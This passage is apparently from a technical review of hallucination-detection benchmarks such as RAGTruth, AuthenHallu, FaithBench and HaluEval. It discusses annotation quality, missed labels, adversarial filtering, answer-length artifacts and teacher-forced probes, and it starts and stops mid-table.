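| Gemma-3-27B | 53.9% | 72.1% | 28.2% | 61.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.9% | 49.8% | 19.5% | 51.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.4% | 49.0% | 18.8% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.9% | 45.8% | 15.8% | 50.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.0% | 27.9% | 7.8% | 38.5% |
| Flag everything | 31.4% | 100% | 100% | 47.8% |

The best model beats the trivial detector by 16 points, and three others beat it by only 3 or 4. Mistral-7B scores 9 points below the trivial detector. Its F1 is low because it rarely flags anything, but its verdicts are still informative, since it flags hallucinated responses more than three times as often as correct ones. With 251 hallucinated responses, each recall figure has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the order of the three models in the middle is unreliable.

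Combining the models by majority vote did not help, and the best combination reached an F1 of 62.7%. When the models judged the second response in each conversation with the first exchange as context, Qwen-3-32B's F1 rose slightly to 64.3%, and the other five models did worse. The largest of the six has 70 billion parameters and none could look anything up, so the results are weak evidence of how well a stronger judge with search could do.

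### Whether research prompts count as ordinary use

AuthenHallu and RAGTruth reflect two views of what makes an error natural. Belikova and Rykov count RAGTruth as natural because its models did the intended task and the errors were found afterwards. Chen and colleagues also call RAGTruth's hallucinations organic. On this view, whether an error is natural depends on how the model produced the answer, and a model does the same work whether it summarises a news article for a researcher or for a reader.

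Ren and colleagues object that questions collected by researchers tend to be simpler and more alike than those of real users. Real users also leave out context, change their minds and ask for things a model cannot do. A model may therefore make different mistakes on the collected questions, even if none of the mistakes are induced. RAGTruth supports this objection to some extent, since its question-answering part has only daily-life questions, each with three passages.

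It seems reasonable to call both RAGTruth and AuthenHallu natural, as long as researchers report who asked the questions and how they were selected. Which dataset is more useful probably depends on what the detector is for. A company whose product answers questions from its own documents would learn more from RAGTruth than from AuthenHallu's casual conversations with a 2023 chatbot, even though only AuthenHallu's users were real. Real users also don't guarantee natural errors, since a benchmark's builders can select the hardest queries, as in HaluEval-Wild.

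### How selection shapes a natural set

Ren and colleagues narrowed a million conversations to 400, and each step changed the mix of errors. Dropping stories and code removed almost half of the conversations that had passed the earlier filters, along with any invented software functions they contained. Choosing conversations near the cluster centres favoured typical queries over unusual ones. In the final sample, the hallucination rate is 60% for mathematics and for questions about dates, and zero for jokes, so a different mix of topics would have given a different prevalence. Vicuna-13B, an early open-weight chatbot, produced 45.75% of the conversations, while GPT-4 produced only five (1.25%). The 31.4% hallucination rate therefore describes this sample rather than chatbots in general.

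Niu and colleagues also narrowed their material to make annotation easier, for instance by using only a few fields of each Yelp record. They gave all six models equal weight, but the models hallucinated at very different rates, so the four open-weight models account for 89% of the hallucinated responses.

Differences like these can raise the score of a detector that has not found any errors. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) warns that features of the task may correlate with the label in RAGTruth, because hallucinations are much more common in data-to-text writing. By the published counts, a detector that flagged every business overview and nothing else would catch 4,254 of the 7,664 hallucinated responses and wrongly flag 1,944 of the 10,126 correct ones, for an AUROC of 0.68. A detector that flagged everything from the open-weight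 models and nothing from OpenAI's would reach 0.70. Such shortcuts can work even when the errors occur naturally. Scoring each task and each model separately would remove these two.

### Disagreement among annotators

Both benchmarks report how often annotators agreed, but in different units. In RAGTruth, two people labelled each response and agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans, with a third review where they differed considerably. AuthenHallu reports a Fleiss's kappa of 0.591. Kappa allows for the fact that people labelling at random would sometimes agree:

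κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ the rate expected by chance. If AuthenHallu's annotators each flagged about 31% of responses, chance agreement would be 57%, and a kappa of 0.591 would mean that two annotators agreed about 82% of the time. If RAGTruth's annotators each flagged 43%, chance agreement would be 51% and their kappa would be about 0.83. These conversions are rough, but the gap is large and has an obvious explanation. RAGTruth's annotators could check a response against a source, while AuthenHallu's had to judge open-ended chat on any subject. Nobody can calculate agreement for the half of AuthenHallu that one person labelled.

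More careful annotation would resolve only some disagreements. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 statements from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, including RAGTruth. They judged 117 (6.7%) mislabelled and 159 (9.1%) ambiguous. One ambiguous item used "Red Devils" for a football club that the source called "United". Whether a reader would accept the statement depends on whether they know that both names can refer to Manchester United.

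The labels affected the ranking of detectors. MiniCheck, a fine-tuned detector, ranked second of nine on the original labels and fifth after Seo and colleagues corrected the mislabelled items and removed the ambiguous ones. They left the four language models they had used to find the suspect items out of the ranking, but using those models could still have favoured LLM judges in general.

Annotators agree even less on exactly which words are wrong. Belikova and Rykov studied Mu-SHROOM, a benchmark in which several people marked the errors in each output. They scored each annotator as if that person were a detector, using the majority judgment of the others as the reference. The average F1 was 0.653 when they counted overlapping characters and 0.288 when they required identical spans. A detector could therefore get a low span-level score even if it disagreed with the annotators only about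 as much as they disagree with each other.

Annotators also have to classify each error they find. The categories do not match one-to-one between benchmarks. For example, AuthenHallu counts a response that ignores the question as a hallucination, but RAGTruth has no category for it. An error that fits none of the listed types may go unmarked or be put in the nearest category. Some types may also be too rare to study. AuthenHallu has nine examples of a model contradicting itself, which is too few to show whether a detector is good at identifying such errors.

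### Errors that annotators miss

If an annotator overlooks an error and labels the response correct, any detector that finds the error is scored as raising a false alarm. Suppose 30 of 100 responses contain a hallucination, and annotators find the 20 obvious ones but miss the 10 subtle ones. A thorough detector catches 18 of the obvious errors and 9 of the subtle ones, while a shallow detector catches the same 18 obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. Each also wrongly flags 7 of the 70 responses that are actually correct.

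| | Thorough detector | Shallow detector |
|---|---|---|
| F1 with all 30 errors labelled | 0.844 | 0.655 |
| F1 with only 20 errors labelled | 0.667 | 0.800 |

Under the annotators' labels, the thorough detector's 9 best catches count as false alarms, and 10 of the shallow detector's misses go uncounted. AUROC, calculated from the flags alone, also wrongly ranks the shallow detector higher, at 0.91 against 0.85. The order reverses because the annotators and the shallow detector miss the same errors. Purely random label noise would not reverse it on average.

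There is good evidence that RAGTruth has many unmarked errors. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project, RAGTruth++, in which two annotators independently reviewed 408 RAGTruth responses. The number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then rechecked the evaluation part of RAGTruth more broadly. A language model flagged 1,546 responses whose original labels differed from its own, and two of the researchers reviewed each one. They found 1.68 times as many hallucinated responses as the original labels had marked.

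Niu and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo, used as a judge, caught 97.9% of the hallucinated responses, but its precision was only 46.9%, meaning that annotators had passed more than half of the responses it flagged. Some of those flags were probably right, though Niu and colleagues took the low precision as a weakness of the judge.

It is hard to determine how many hallucinations annotators missed, because LLM judges also flag sound text. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested three judges on 176 RAGTruth answers that annotators had marked as clean. The judges labelled 74.4%, 78.4% and 97.7% of them as hallucinated. This spread suggests that at least one judge is too strict, and the paper says its data cannot establish whether the annotators or the judges were mistaken. A tenfold rise in marked spans may also partly reflect a stricter standard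 for what counts as unsupported, as well as errors that people overlooked.

People who review disputed labels often agree with the models. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 disputed items from SummEval, a set of machine-written news summaries. In 34 of these items, two LLM judges had both found a hallucination in a summary labelled consistent, and the reviewers agreed with the judges on all 34. But the reviewers had read the judges' reasons before deciding, which may have influenced them.

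Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, avoided this problem by hiding both the original labels and the models' labels from their reviewers. They still found wrong labels in 16.9% of their sample from a summarisation dataset and 21.2% of their sample from a dialogue dataset.

Annotators also label correct statements as errors. In one of Nahum and colleagues' examples, the source identified Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the response "She is the nominee in 2016" was labelled inconsistent. After Seo and colleagues corrected labels and set aside ambiguous items in the collection they checked, the number of statements labelled unsupported fell from 869 to 693, and the number labelled supported rose slightly. Among the 100 statements from RAGTruth in their sample, the number labelled supported stayed at 50.

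That seems to conflict with the RAGTruth++ result, but the tasks differed. Seo and colleagues judged one statement at a time, while RAGTruth's annotators had to search whole responses, six to a page, where an unsupported detail is much easier to overlook.

Errors that annotators miss can also harm a detector trained on their labels. LettuceDetect was trained on RAGTruth's original labels, which would have trained it to accept whatever the annotators overlooked. When Yu and colleagues tested it on the RAGTruth++ labels, 92.1% of the responses it flagged were hallucinated, but it caught only 23.3% of the hallucinated responses. Low recall would be expected from a detector trained on incomplete labels, although the two detectors based on prompted language models had even lower recall.

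### Strong models and ageing benchmarks

Better models make fewer errors for annotators to find. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that in RAGTruth's question-answering part, 51.2% of responses from Llama-2-7B contain a hallucination, compared with 4.4% of those from GPT-4. In a dataset that pools responses from several models, most errors therefore come from the weakest ones.

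A large annotation effort can yield few naturally occurring hallucinations. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts checked 1,161 conference peer reviews against the papers under review and found 20 hallucinations, or 1.7%. The reviewers made these errors themselves, so the rate does not measure any model's error rate, but having so few examples would make a detector's recall just as uncertain on model output. With 20 hallucinations, a recall of 0.8 has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

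Sets of naturally occurring hallucinations also become outdated. Chen and colleagues remark that a benchmark is only "as relevant as the LLMs it has employed". RAGTruth and AuthenHallu both consist of text from 2023 models, which made mistakes that current models may no longer make. A high score on either set is therefore weak evidence that a detector would catch a current model's errors, which are rarer and may well be harder to spot.

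The age of a dataset also causes problems for some detectors. A consistency detector can no longer sample from a hosted model once the company withdraws it. Facts can change as well, so a chatbot's answer about current events that was correct in 2023 could look wrong to someone who checked it two years later.

One remedy is to rerun the old prompts on newer models, but the new responses then need labels. *LEMON* (2026), a paper on monitoring newly released models, extends RAGTruth with responses from Mistral-Nemo-12B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Another model, Qwen2.5-32B, marked the hallucinations using RAGTruth's original instructions to judges. In a sample that was checked, it rarely missed a clear hallucination but often flagged sound text, especially in question answering and data-to-text writing. Human annotators tended instead to miss hallucinations in the original responses, so a detector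 could score differently on the old and new parts of the set just because the labellers were different.

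## Benchmarks filtered to keep the hard cases

Some benchmarks contain genuine errors but keep only the hard cases, which researchers call adversarial selection or adversarial filtering. A builder can select questions by how well a model answered them. TruthfulQA, for example, dropped most of the questions that GPT-3 got right. A builder can also keep the outputs on which a set of detectors disagreed. This affects detectors' scores directly, because the results usually include the detectors used as filters or closely related ones.

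### How FaithBench chose its summaries

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) selected summaries on which detectors disagreed. The summaries came from a public leaderboard run by the company Vectara, for which dozens of models had summarised short passages. FaithBench used ten of those models, from eight families. Some of the passages were designed to elicit errors, so the benchmark mixes elicited errors with natural ones. One such passage mentioned a song called "Hourglass" by the duo Disclosure alongside James Taylor's album of the same name, and GPT-4o wrote that the song appears on the album.

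Bao and colleagues used five detectors to find challenging summaries. Three were trained models (True-NLI, TrueTeacher and HHEM-2.1-Open) and two were LLM judges (GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo). A summary counted as challenging if the detectors did not all give it the same label. The team kept 115 passages for which at least seven of the ten summaries were challenging, then removed passages that were garbled or required knowledge of European sports, which left 75 passages and 750 summaries. Because the team selected whole passages, the benchmark can include summaries that all five detectors labeled the same way.

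Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labelled the summaries, with at least two on each. They sorted errors into unwanted, benign (missing from the passage but true or a fair inference) and questionable. They worked alone first, then discussed their disagreements. For summaries that were clearly consistent or clearly unwanted, their final agreement was 0.749 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, allows for chance agreement. Before the discussions, agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

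To score detectors, Bao and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated if it had an unwanted or questionable error. By their published rates, about 67% of the summaries did. They reported balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hallucinated summaries a detector flags and the share of sound summaries it passes, so chance is 50%. RAGAS, which split each summary into claims and had GPT-4o check each one, scored highest at 62.3%. GPT-4o judging whole summaries reached 56.2%, and the three trained filters scored between 51.0% and 52.9%.

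### Three detectors and a filter

A made-up example shows why such scores are hard to interpret. Suppose detector A labels 90% of 1,000 outputs correctly, detector B labels 80% correctly, and their mistakes are independent, so B is equally likely to be wrong whether or not A is.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 720 | 180 |
| A wrong | 80 | 20 |

The builder keeps only the 260 outputs on which A and B disagree. A is right on 180 of them (69%) and B on 80 (31%). A third detector, C, is also right on 80% of the full set, and its mistakes are independent of A's and B's. C is therefore still right on about 80% of the 260 outputs and outranks A there, although it makes twice as many mistakes as A on the full set.

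The filter preserves A's lead over B. A gets 100 more outputs right than B in both sets, because outputs on which both succeed or both fail don't affect the difference between them. But the filter distorts comparisons with C, which was not used to select the outputs. If the builder adds C to the filters and keeps every output on which the three do not all agree, about 420 remain. A then scores 77% and B and C score 53% each, which restores the original order.

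Real detectors rarely make independent mistakes, since many are trained on similar data or use the same language model. If C made exactly the same mistakes as B, it would score 31% on the 260 outputs. If it missed everything that A missed, plus 100 spread evenly over the rest, it would score 62% and rank below A. Depending on which 200 outputs it gets wrong, C could score anything from 23% to 100%.

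The effect on scores also depends on how many mistakes the filters share. If B repeats all 100 of A's mistakes and adds 100 of its own, they disagree only on those additional 100, and A scores 100%. A's score is above its original 90% if B shares at least 88 of A's mistakes. With less overlap, selection lowers both scores. Selection by disagreement therefore tends to lower the scores of the filters and similar detectors more than those of other detectors. The main exception is a strong filter when the weaker filters repeat nearly all of its mistakes.

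The filter also discards the 20 outputs that both A and B got wrong. These are in a sense the hardest, and the more often the filters make the same mistakes, the more of these outputs a benchmark of "hard cases" will lack.

### Measurements of the effect

The clearest recent measurement comes from exam questions, not hallucinations. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) looked for questions in a Ukrainian exam for judges that a model could answer from the four options alone. He used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the filter and removed the questions it could guess, which left 8,128 of 11,990. With the question hidden, Haiku answered 80% of a sample of the removed questions correctly but only 20.4% of the kept ones, a gap of 60 percentage points. For twelve other models the gap ranged from 4.5 to 42 points, and GPT-5.6 still answered 51.5% of the kept questions correctly.

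Models that chose the same options as Haiku more often also tended to lose more from the selection. The correlation was 0.89 across the twelve models, but it fell to 0.58 without one model that answered "A" almost every time. This matches the example, in which the filter loses most and detectors that make similar mistakes also lose. The size of the effect may be quite different for hallucination detectors.

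*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used 18 language models in turn to filter easy items out of four language-understanding datasets, then tested all 18 on what remained. Stronger filters generally lowered every model's score. A model that shared its base model with the filter usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. Models unrelated to the filter also changed rank from one filter to another. On two of the datasets, the strongest filters left most scores between about 35% and 45%, close enough that a few items can decide the order.

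Even so, questions that one model gets wrong are usually harder for other models too. *CaTS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark on describing time series, has a hard subset of about 7,000 questions that the model Qwen 2.5 Omni answered wrongly. Five other models all scored lower on these questions than on the ones Qwen had answered correctly, by 5 to 29 points. Qwen's own gap is 100 points because its answers determined the split, so that gap overstates how much harder the subset is for Qwen.

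### FaithBench's filters on other benchmarks

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, provide data for checking whether FaithBench shows the same effect. They tested 19 combinations of detector and prompt on whole summaries from FaithBench and three other collections, including RAGTruth's summaries. They warn that the detectors used to select FaithBench's examples may score lower on it than they otherwise would. For some of these combinations, the table compares balanced accuracy on FaithBench with the average on the other three collections. The "filtering prompt" is the one the GPT judges used during selection, and the "FACTS prompt" comes from a separate Google benchmark.

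| Detector | Used as a filter | Other three | FaithBench | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, filtering prompt | Yes | 82.4% | 62.5% | 19.9 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Yes | 70.1% | 52.6% | 17.5 |
| TrueTeacher | Yes | 65.5% | 53.3% | 12.2 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | No | 79.4% | 55.7% | 23.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, filtering prompt | No | 81.0% | 58.3% | 22.7 |
| AlignScore-base | No | 65.7% | 51.3% | 14.4 |
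| o3-mini, filtering prompt | No | 80.5% | 63.3% | 17.2 |
| o3-mini, FACTS prompt | No | 77.0% | 68.8% | 8.2 |

GPT-4o with the filtering prompt has the highest average of all 19 on the other collections but comes fifth on FaithBench, much as A falls behind C in the example. However, Bespoke-MiniCheck and Qwen-2.5-72B lost more than any of the filters did, even though they were not filters themselves. The comparison does not show whether they make mistakes similar to those of the filters or FaithBench is harder for unrelated reasons, such as its trick passages.

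Tamber and colleagues tried the filtering prompt and the FACTS prompt with six language models, and all six lost 5 to 12 points more on FaithBench with the filtering prompt. This would make sense if judges that share a prompt make similar mistakes. However, Bao and colleagues found that the prompt from the same source as the filtering prompt did better on FaithBench than the FACTS prompt for all four OpenAI models they tested. They used somewhat different versions of the prompts and a different rule for combining labels. The evidence that FaithBench penalises detectors resembling its filters is therefore suggestive at best.

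The preprint of *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) used a smaller set of 660 summaries, on which the best balanced accuracy was about 58%, so papers citing FaithBench may give different figures. The preprint also includes the GPT-3.5 judge, one of the filters, which scored 44.9%. This is below chance, as the example predicts for a weak filter, but not by much more than sampling error.

### Doubtful labels among the hard cases

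Another risk is that the items strong models fail are often mislabelled. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks and ranked items by how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the official answer. GPT-5.4, after weighing the judgements of several strong models, classed 91.5% of the top 200 as mislabelled, leaving aside items with no clear right answer. A benchmark builder who kept the items that strong models "failed" would therefore keep many of these errors.

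Seo and colleagues inspected 344 contested statements by hand when correcting their fact-checking collection, and found that the models were wrong on only 68. Their procedure made a low count more likely, because it kept only cases in which LLM judges approved of the reasoning behind a model's verdict.

FaithBench avoids part of this problem because it selected summaries on which detectors disagreed with each other, rather than with an existing label, and people labelled the summaries afterwards. Ambiguous summaries are still likely to divide detectors, and Phang and colleagues found that stronger filters kept more of the items on which human annotators had disagreed.

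There is some evidence that FaithBench's labels are not mostly noise. When Tamber and colleagues gave o3-mini the human annotations for the other nine summaries of the same passage, its balanced accuracy rose to 84.0%, which would not have happened if the labels were random. But o3-mini could also see from the annotations which mistakes that passage tends to cause, so the score does not measure how well it would do on a new passage.

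### What a filtered set can be used for

The best argument for filtering is that expert labels are expensive. Bao and colleagues reason that people add little by labelling obvious hallucinations, which automatic detectors already catch. In the example, a builder who only wants to compare A with B can label 260 outputs instead of 1,000 without losing any information needed for the comparison.

Unfiltered sets may also fail to separate strong detectors. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, asked seven LLM judges to choose the better of two answers, one of which contained a planted error. On the full set, most judges scored above 90% under most conditions, which left little room for differences between them. On a subset of 245 items that at least one judge had got wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 89.7% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 80.5%.

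The team recognised that selecting items by the judges' own mistakes was circular, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro make another 139 items harder without using those mistakes. This removes the direct circularity, although Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the seven judges.

A filtered set is useful for finding where detectors fail. For nine of the 13 detectors in FaithBench's error analysis, more than 70% of the mistakes were unwanted hallucinations that the detector had labeled consistent. The high proportion of hallucinated summaries partly explains this, but a developer can still read the missed cases and look for patterns.

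A benchmark filtered to keep the hard cases cannot show how often detectors fail in ordinary use, or how often models hallucinate. In FaithBench, 53% of GPT-4o's summaries contain an unwanted or questionable error, but the passages were chosen because detectors disagreed on them. Bao and colleagues caution that their rankings of models and detectors may not hold for all summaries.

A builder could estimate the overall failure rate by also labelling a random sample of the discarded outputs. If a share k of the outputs was kept, then

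overall accuracy = k × (accuracy on kept outputs) + (1 − k) × (accuracy on discarded outputs).

In the example, k is 0.26. A is right on 69.2% of the kept outputs and 97.3% of the discarded ones, which combine to give its original accuracy of 90%. Labelling 100 of the 740 discarded outputs would be enough to estimate A's overall accuracy to within about 2 percentage points, which is precise enough to show that A is better than C.

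## Tests for clues left behind by the construction

A construction artifact is a pattern that predicts an item's label without revealing the error. Researchers can look for one by hiding the information a detector should need. For example, they can test whether a classifier given only each answer's length can still tell hallucinated answers from correct ones.

### Predicting the label from length

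In HaluEval's question-answering part, answer length is a very strong clue to whether an answer is hallucinated. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) advised readers not to use HaluEval and linked to an analysis of its answer lengths. A rule that labels every answer longer than 27 characters as hallucinated is right for 93.3% of the items, compared with 62.6% for GPT-3.5 used as an LLM judge. In HaluEval's dialogues and summaries, the best length rules are right for 67% to 83% of the items.

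*Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (Preiß, 2025) includes a HaluEval item that shows why fabricated answers tend to be longer than correct ones. It asks which of two magazines started first. The correct answer, "Arthur's Magazine", has 17 characters, and the fabricated one, "First for Women was started first.", has 34. The correct answers come from HotpotQA, an older question collection whose answers are often just a name, while ChatGPT tended to write a sentence when it fabricated an answer. Its instructions allowed about five extra words, which is a lot next to a two-word answer. A rule based on length would miss the false answer "Highway 70", which is exactly as long as the correct "Highway 60", but few of HaluEval's false answers match the correct ones so closely.

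Other paired datasets have similar clues. *Judging by the Cover* trains an audit classifier to separate correct from incorrect answers by such clues, and reports an AUROC of 0.973 on HaluEval's questions, 0.821 on MedHallu, a medical set, and 0.715 on TruthfulQA. It attributes the HaluEval result to answer length. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examines 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about financial filings. The hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and the correct ones 35.0. The presence of a digit is a much weaker clue, because 71.1% of hallucinated answers and 66.9% of correct ones contain one. Flagging every answer with a digit would give an AUROC of only 0.52.

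Length can also predict naturally occurring errors. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) had two small models answer questions from three collections and used GPT-4o-mini to label the answers. Length alone gave AUROCs from 0.62 to 0.73. With example answers in the prompt, its AUROC averaged 0.67 for one model and 0.69 for the other, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy, which needs ten extra samples per question.

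Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations, which could inflate the effect, because a refusal is usually a full sentence and a correct answer may be one word. But refusals cannot explain all of it, because the highest score for length, 0.729, came from a run in which the model refused only 11 of 3,842 questions. *HalluCXR* (2026) reports a stronger effect in models that describe chest X-rays, where length gives an AUROC of 0.782. The AUROC fell to 0.449 on questions that called for short, specific answers.

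A difference in length is therefore not proof of an artifact, since a model may write more when it makes things up. HaluEval's difference is a problem because it is large and mostly reflects who wrote each answer, though Janiak and colleagues take it as further evidence that hallucinated answers tend to be longer. A detector that relies on this difference would do much worse on text from a single model.

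Researchers can also test whether a detector depends on length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides outputs into four equal groups by length and scores its detector within each. The AUROC stays between 0.955 and 0.980, so differences in length between the groups cannot explain the result. It drops to 0.865 for the longest tenth, but that group has only 31 outputs, so the figure is very uncertain.

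*The First Token Knows* (2026) instead uses correlation to test a detector based on a model's confidence at the start of its answer. Confidence is lower when answers are longer, but this could be only because wrong answers are both longer and less confident. The paper therefore removes the effect of correctness from both length and confidence and correlates what is left. On one question set, the correlations shrink from around −0.14 to around −0.03. On another, for two of three models, they shrink only from about −0.24 to −0.18, so the detector partly tracks length there.

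### Hiding the evidence

A broader test lets a classifier read the answer but not the evidence. Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a detector on HaluEval and then removed the source passages from the test items. These are its F1 scores:

| HaluEval part | With the source | Without the source |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.97 | 0.96 |
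| Summaries | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Dialogues | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Removing the source lowered F1 from 0.91 to 0.82 across all three parts, and Chundru and Biswas concluded that the detector compares answers with their sources instead of exploiting surface patterns. That conclusion is reasonable for summaries, where the detector without the source scored only slightly above 0.667, the F1 from flagging everything in a balanced set. For questions, the results suggest that the detector does exploit surface patterns, because its F1 barely fell when it could no longer check answers against the source.

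Chundru and Biswas suggest that the detector recognised implausible names and numbers from the question and answer. It may have done so in some cases, but a rule based on length alone does nearly as well. The detector they ran had also been trained with the passages. A stricter test would be to train a new detector without them, so that it could learn whatever clues the answers contain. The drop for summaries might then be smaller.

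A good score without evidence can also reflect knowledge of the subject. One of TruthfulQA's false answers, to a question about eating watermelon seeds, is "You grow watermelons in your stomach." A classifier can reject that answer without a source or an artifact. Length alone is a cleaner test because a classifier that sees only the number of characters in an answer can't use such knowledge.

TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version has a different weakness, because comparing the answers can reveal the correct one. TurnTrout reports that a simple procedure could in theory choose the right answer 79.6% of the time without the question. It eliminates any answer that implies another, since only one can be correct, and looks for the odd one out. An implementation reached 66.6%, compared with 22.4% for guessing. Because the procedure relies on comparing answers, it would not help a detector that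 is given one answer at a time.

*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* addresses such shortcuts with a two-choice version in which the wrong answer resembles the right one in length and format where possible. It also notes that the TruthfulQA team's tests in 2021 and 2022 had not found models making much use of them. HaluEval also contains a clue that some detectors may not use. GPT-3.5's score of 62.6% suggests that it did not use answer length, presumably because nobody had told it that long answers were usually false. A probe or fine-tuned detector trained on HaluEval would learn this from the labels. Artifacts can therefore raise the scores of trained detectors while leaving those of LLM judges almost unchanged, which would alter their ranking.

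Another remedy is to delete the items that reveal the label. *Judging by the Cover* removes pairs until its audit classifier scores close to chance, then restores any it can without raising the score again. For TruthfulQA, this keeps 476 of 790 pairs with an AUROC of at most 0.53. HaluEval would presumably lose a larger share. The procedure removes only clues that the audit classifier can find, so a more capable detector might find others.

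### Whether hallucinated items stand apart

Chen and colleagues looked for differences between hallucinated and correct items without choosing a clue in advance. They used a language model to turn each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its text, and compressed the embeddings into a two-dimensional map with UMAP. On the map, HaluEval's hallucinated items lie apart from its correct ones, while in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ the two are mixed. Chen and colleagues conclude that fabricated hallucinations can look natural to a person and still be easier for a detector to recognise.

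The map was fitted using the labels of the training items, and the test items were then placed on it. Because the fitting uses the labels to pull the classes apart where it can, the map is best understood as a trained classifier whose results the reader judges by eye. The contrast between the benchmarks is still informative, since all three maps were fitted with labels, but the map does not identify what separates HaluEval's classes. Length, ChatGPT's style or more blatant errors could each produce the same picture.

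Authorship is probably part of the explanation. In RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, the same models wrote the correct and incorrect answers, whereas in HaluEval, ChatGPT wrote only the false ones. It would be useful to map HaluEval again with answers matched for length. If the classes still separated, length could not be the only cause.

### Text the inspected model did not write

Some clues affect only probes and detectors based on word probabilities, because the inspected model did not choose the words in a fabricated item. Researchers feed it the finished answer and record its response to each word, a procedure called teacher forcing.

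Suppose a model has read the passage about Zilpo Road and gives "60" a probability of 0.9 and "70" a probability of 0.02. The surprisal of a word, −ln p, is 0.11 for "60" and 3.91 for "70", so a detector that flags words with high surprisal would easily catch the fabricated answer. Suppose instead that the model misreads the passage, gives "70" a probability of 0.5 and "60" 0.4, and writes "U.S. Highway 70" itself. The surprisal of "70" is then 0.69, much closer to that of a correct answer.

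A fabricated answer can include words that the model rates as less probable than an alternative, whereas a model that always writes its most probable next word never produces such words. A probe could pick up the same difference, because a model's activations may reflect that a word was improbable. It would then be detecting a mismatch between the answer and the model's predictions, which may be absent when the model makes the mistake itself.

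The evidence for this mechanism is mixed. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested a detector that averages the log-probabilities of an answer's words. It should do well if fabricated answers are consistently surprising, but its AUROC on HaluEval was 0.49. A classifier trained on several statistics of the same probabilities, including their variance and trend over the answer, reached 0.87.

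One possible explanation is that ChatGPT's full sentences contain many easily predicted words, such as "was started first", which offset the surprising ones in the average. The trained classifier could then be distinguishing full sentences from bare names. It scored 0.52 on RAGTruth. So the probabilities help to separate HaluEval's classes, but perhaps more because the answers differ in format than because false facts are less predictable.

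*UHGEval* (2023), a Chinese benchmark, questioned whether deliberately induced errors reflect a model's real mistakes. Unless the inspected model wrote the false answer itself, a probe reads that model's activations on someone else's text, however realistic the answer is.

The direct solution is to use HaluEval only as a source of questions. In *CHORD* (2026), models receive the passage and the question and write their own answers without seeing the fabricated one, which is used only to help grade theirs. This takes more work because the new answers need labels. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), labels from the three best automatic judges differed from a human annotator's on 4–5% of short answers and on 18–19% of complete answers of at least 96 tokens.

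Preiß tried another approach that needs no new grading. He gave a model a question with a correct or false answer, asked it whether the answer was true, and used a probe to predict whether the model's verdict was wrong. This tests the probe on the model's own mistakes, even though the model didn't write the answers. On HaluEval, the best versions of the probe reached an F1 of 0.82.

However, length can still be a clue in this design. If a model accepted every answer, its verdicts would be wrong on exactly the fabricated ones, so length would predict the probe's labels as well as before. Judging a finished answer is also a different task from writing one, so a probe that detects wrong verdicts might not detect wrong answers.

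### What PARALLAX measured

*PARALLAX* is the broadest attempt to measure these effects in probes. It covers 22 detection methods, 12 models and 6 datasets, but it tests all the methods on only one model, Llama-3.3-70B. It tests four methods on the other eleven models, using two datasets.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a legal dataset as teacher-forced. They describe RAGTruth and HaluBench as live-generated, meaning that a model answers freely and someone labels the answer afterwards. They argue that high scores on the teacher-forced datasets mostly reflect how the items were built.

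The paper's most direct evidence comes from its own probe, DRIFT. The probe averages a model's activations over the answer at each of four upper layers and passes the differences between layers to a linear classifier. DRIFT scored 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to HaluEval questions.

One would expect a drop if the probe had relied on the length clue, on foreign text or on both. But the new wrong answers have a different author, a different style and probably subtler errors, any of which could also lower the score. The paper does not explain how the new answers were labelled, how many were wrong, or whether the probe was retrained on them. A 70-billion-parameter model given a short passage would probably answer most of the questions correctly, so the score could be based on only a few wrong answers.

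Wrong labels alone are unlikely to explain the drop. Good judges disagree with a person on about 20% of long answers. If a random 20% of the labels in each class were wrong, a measured 0.62 would correspond to a true 0.70, which is still far below 0.96.

A more serious difficulty is that the starting figure varies within the paper. These are DRIFT's scores with Llama-3.3-70B in three different sets of results, beside a text baseline discussed below:

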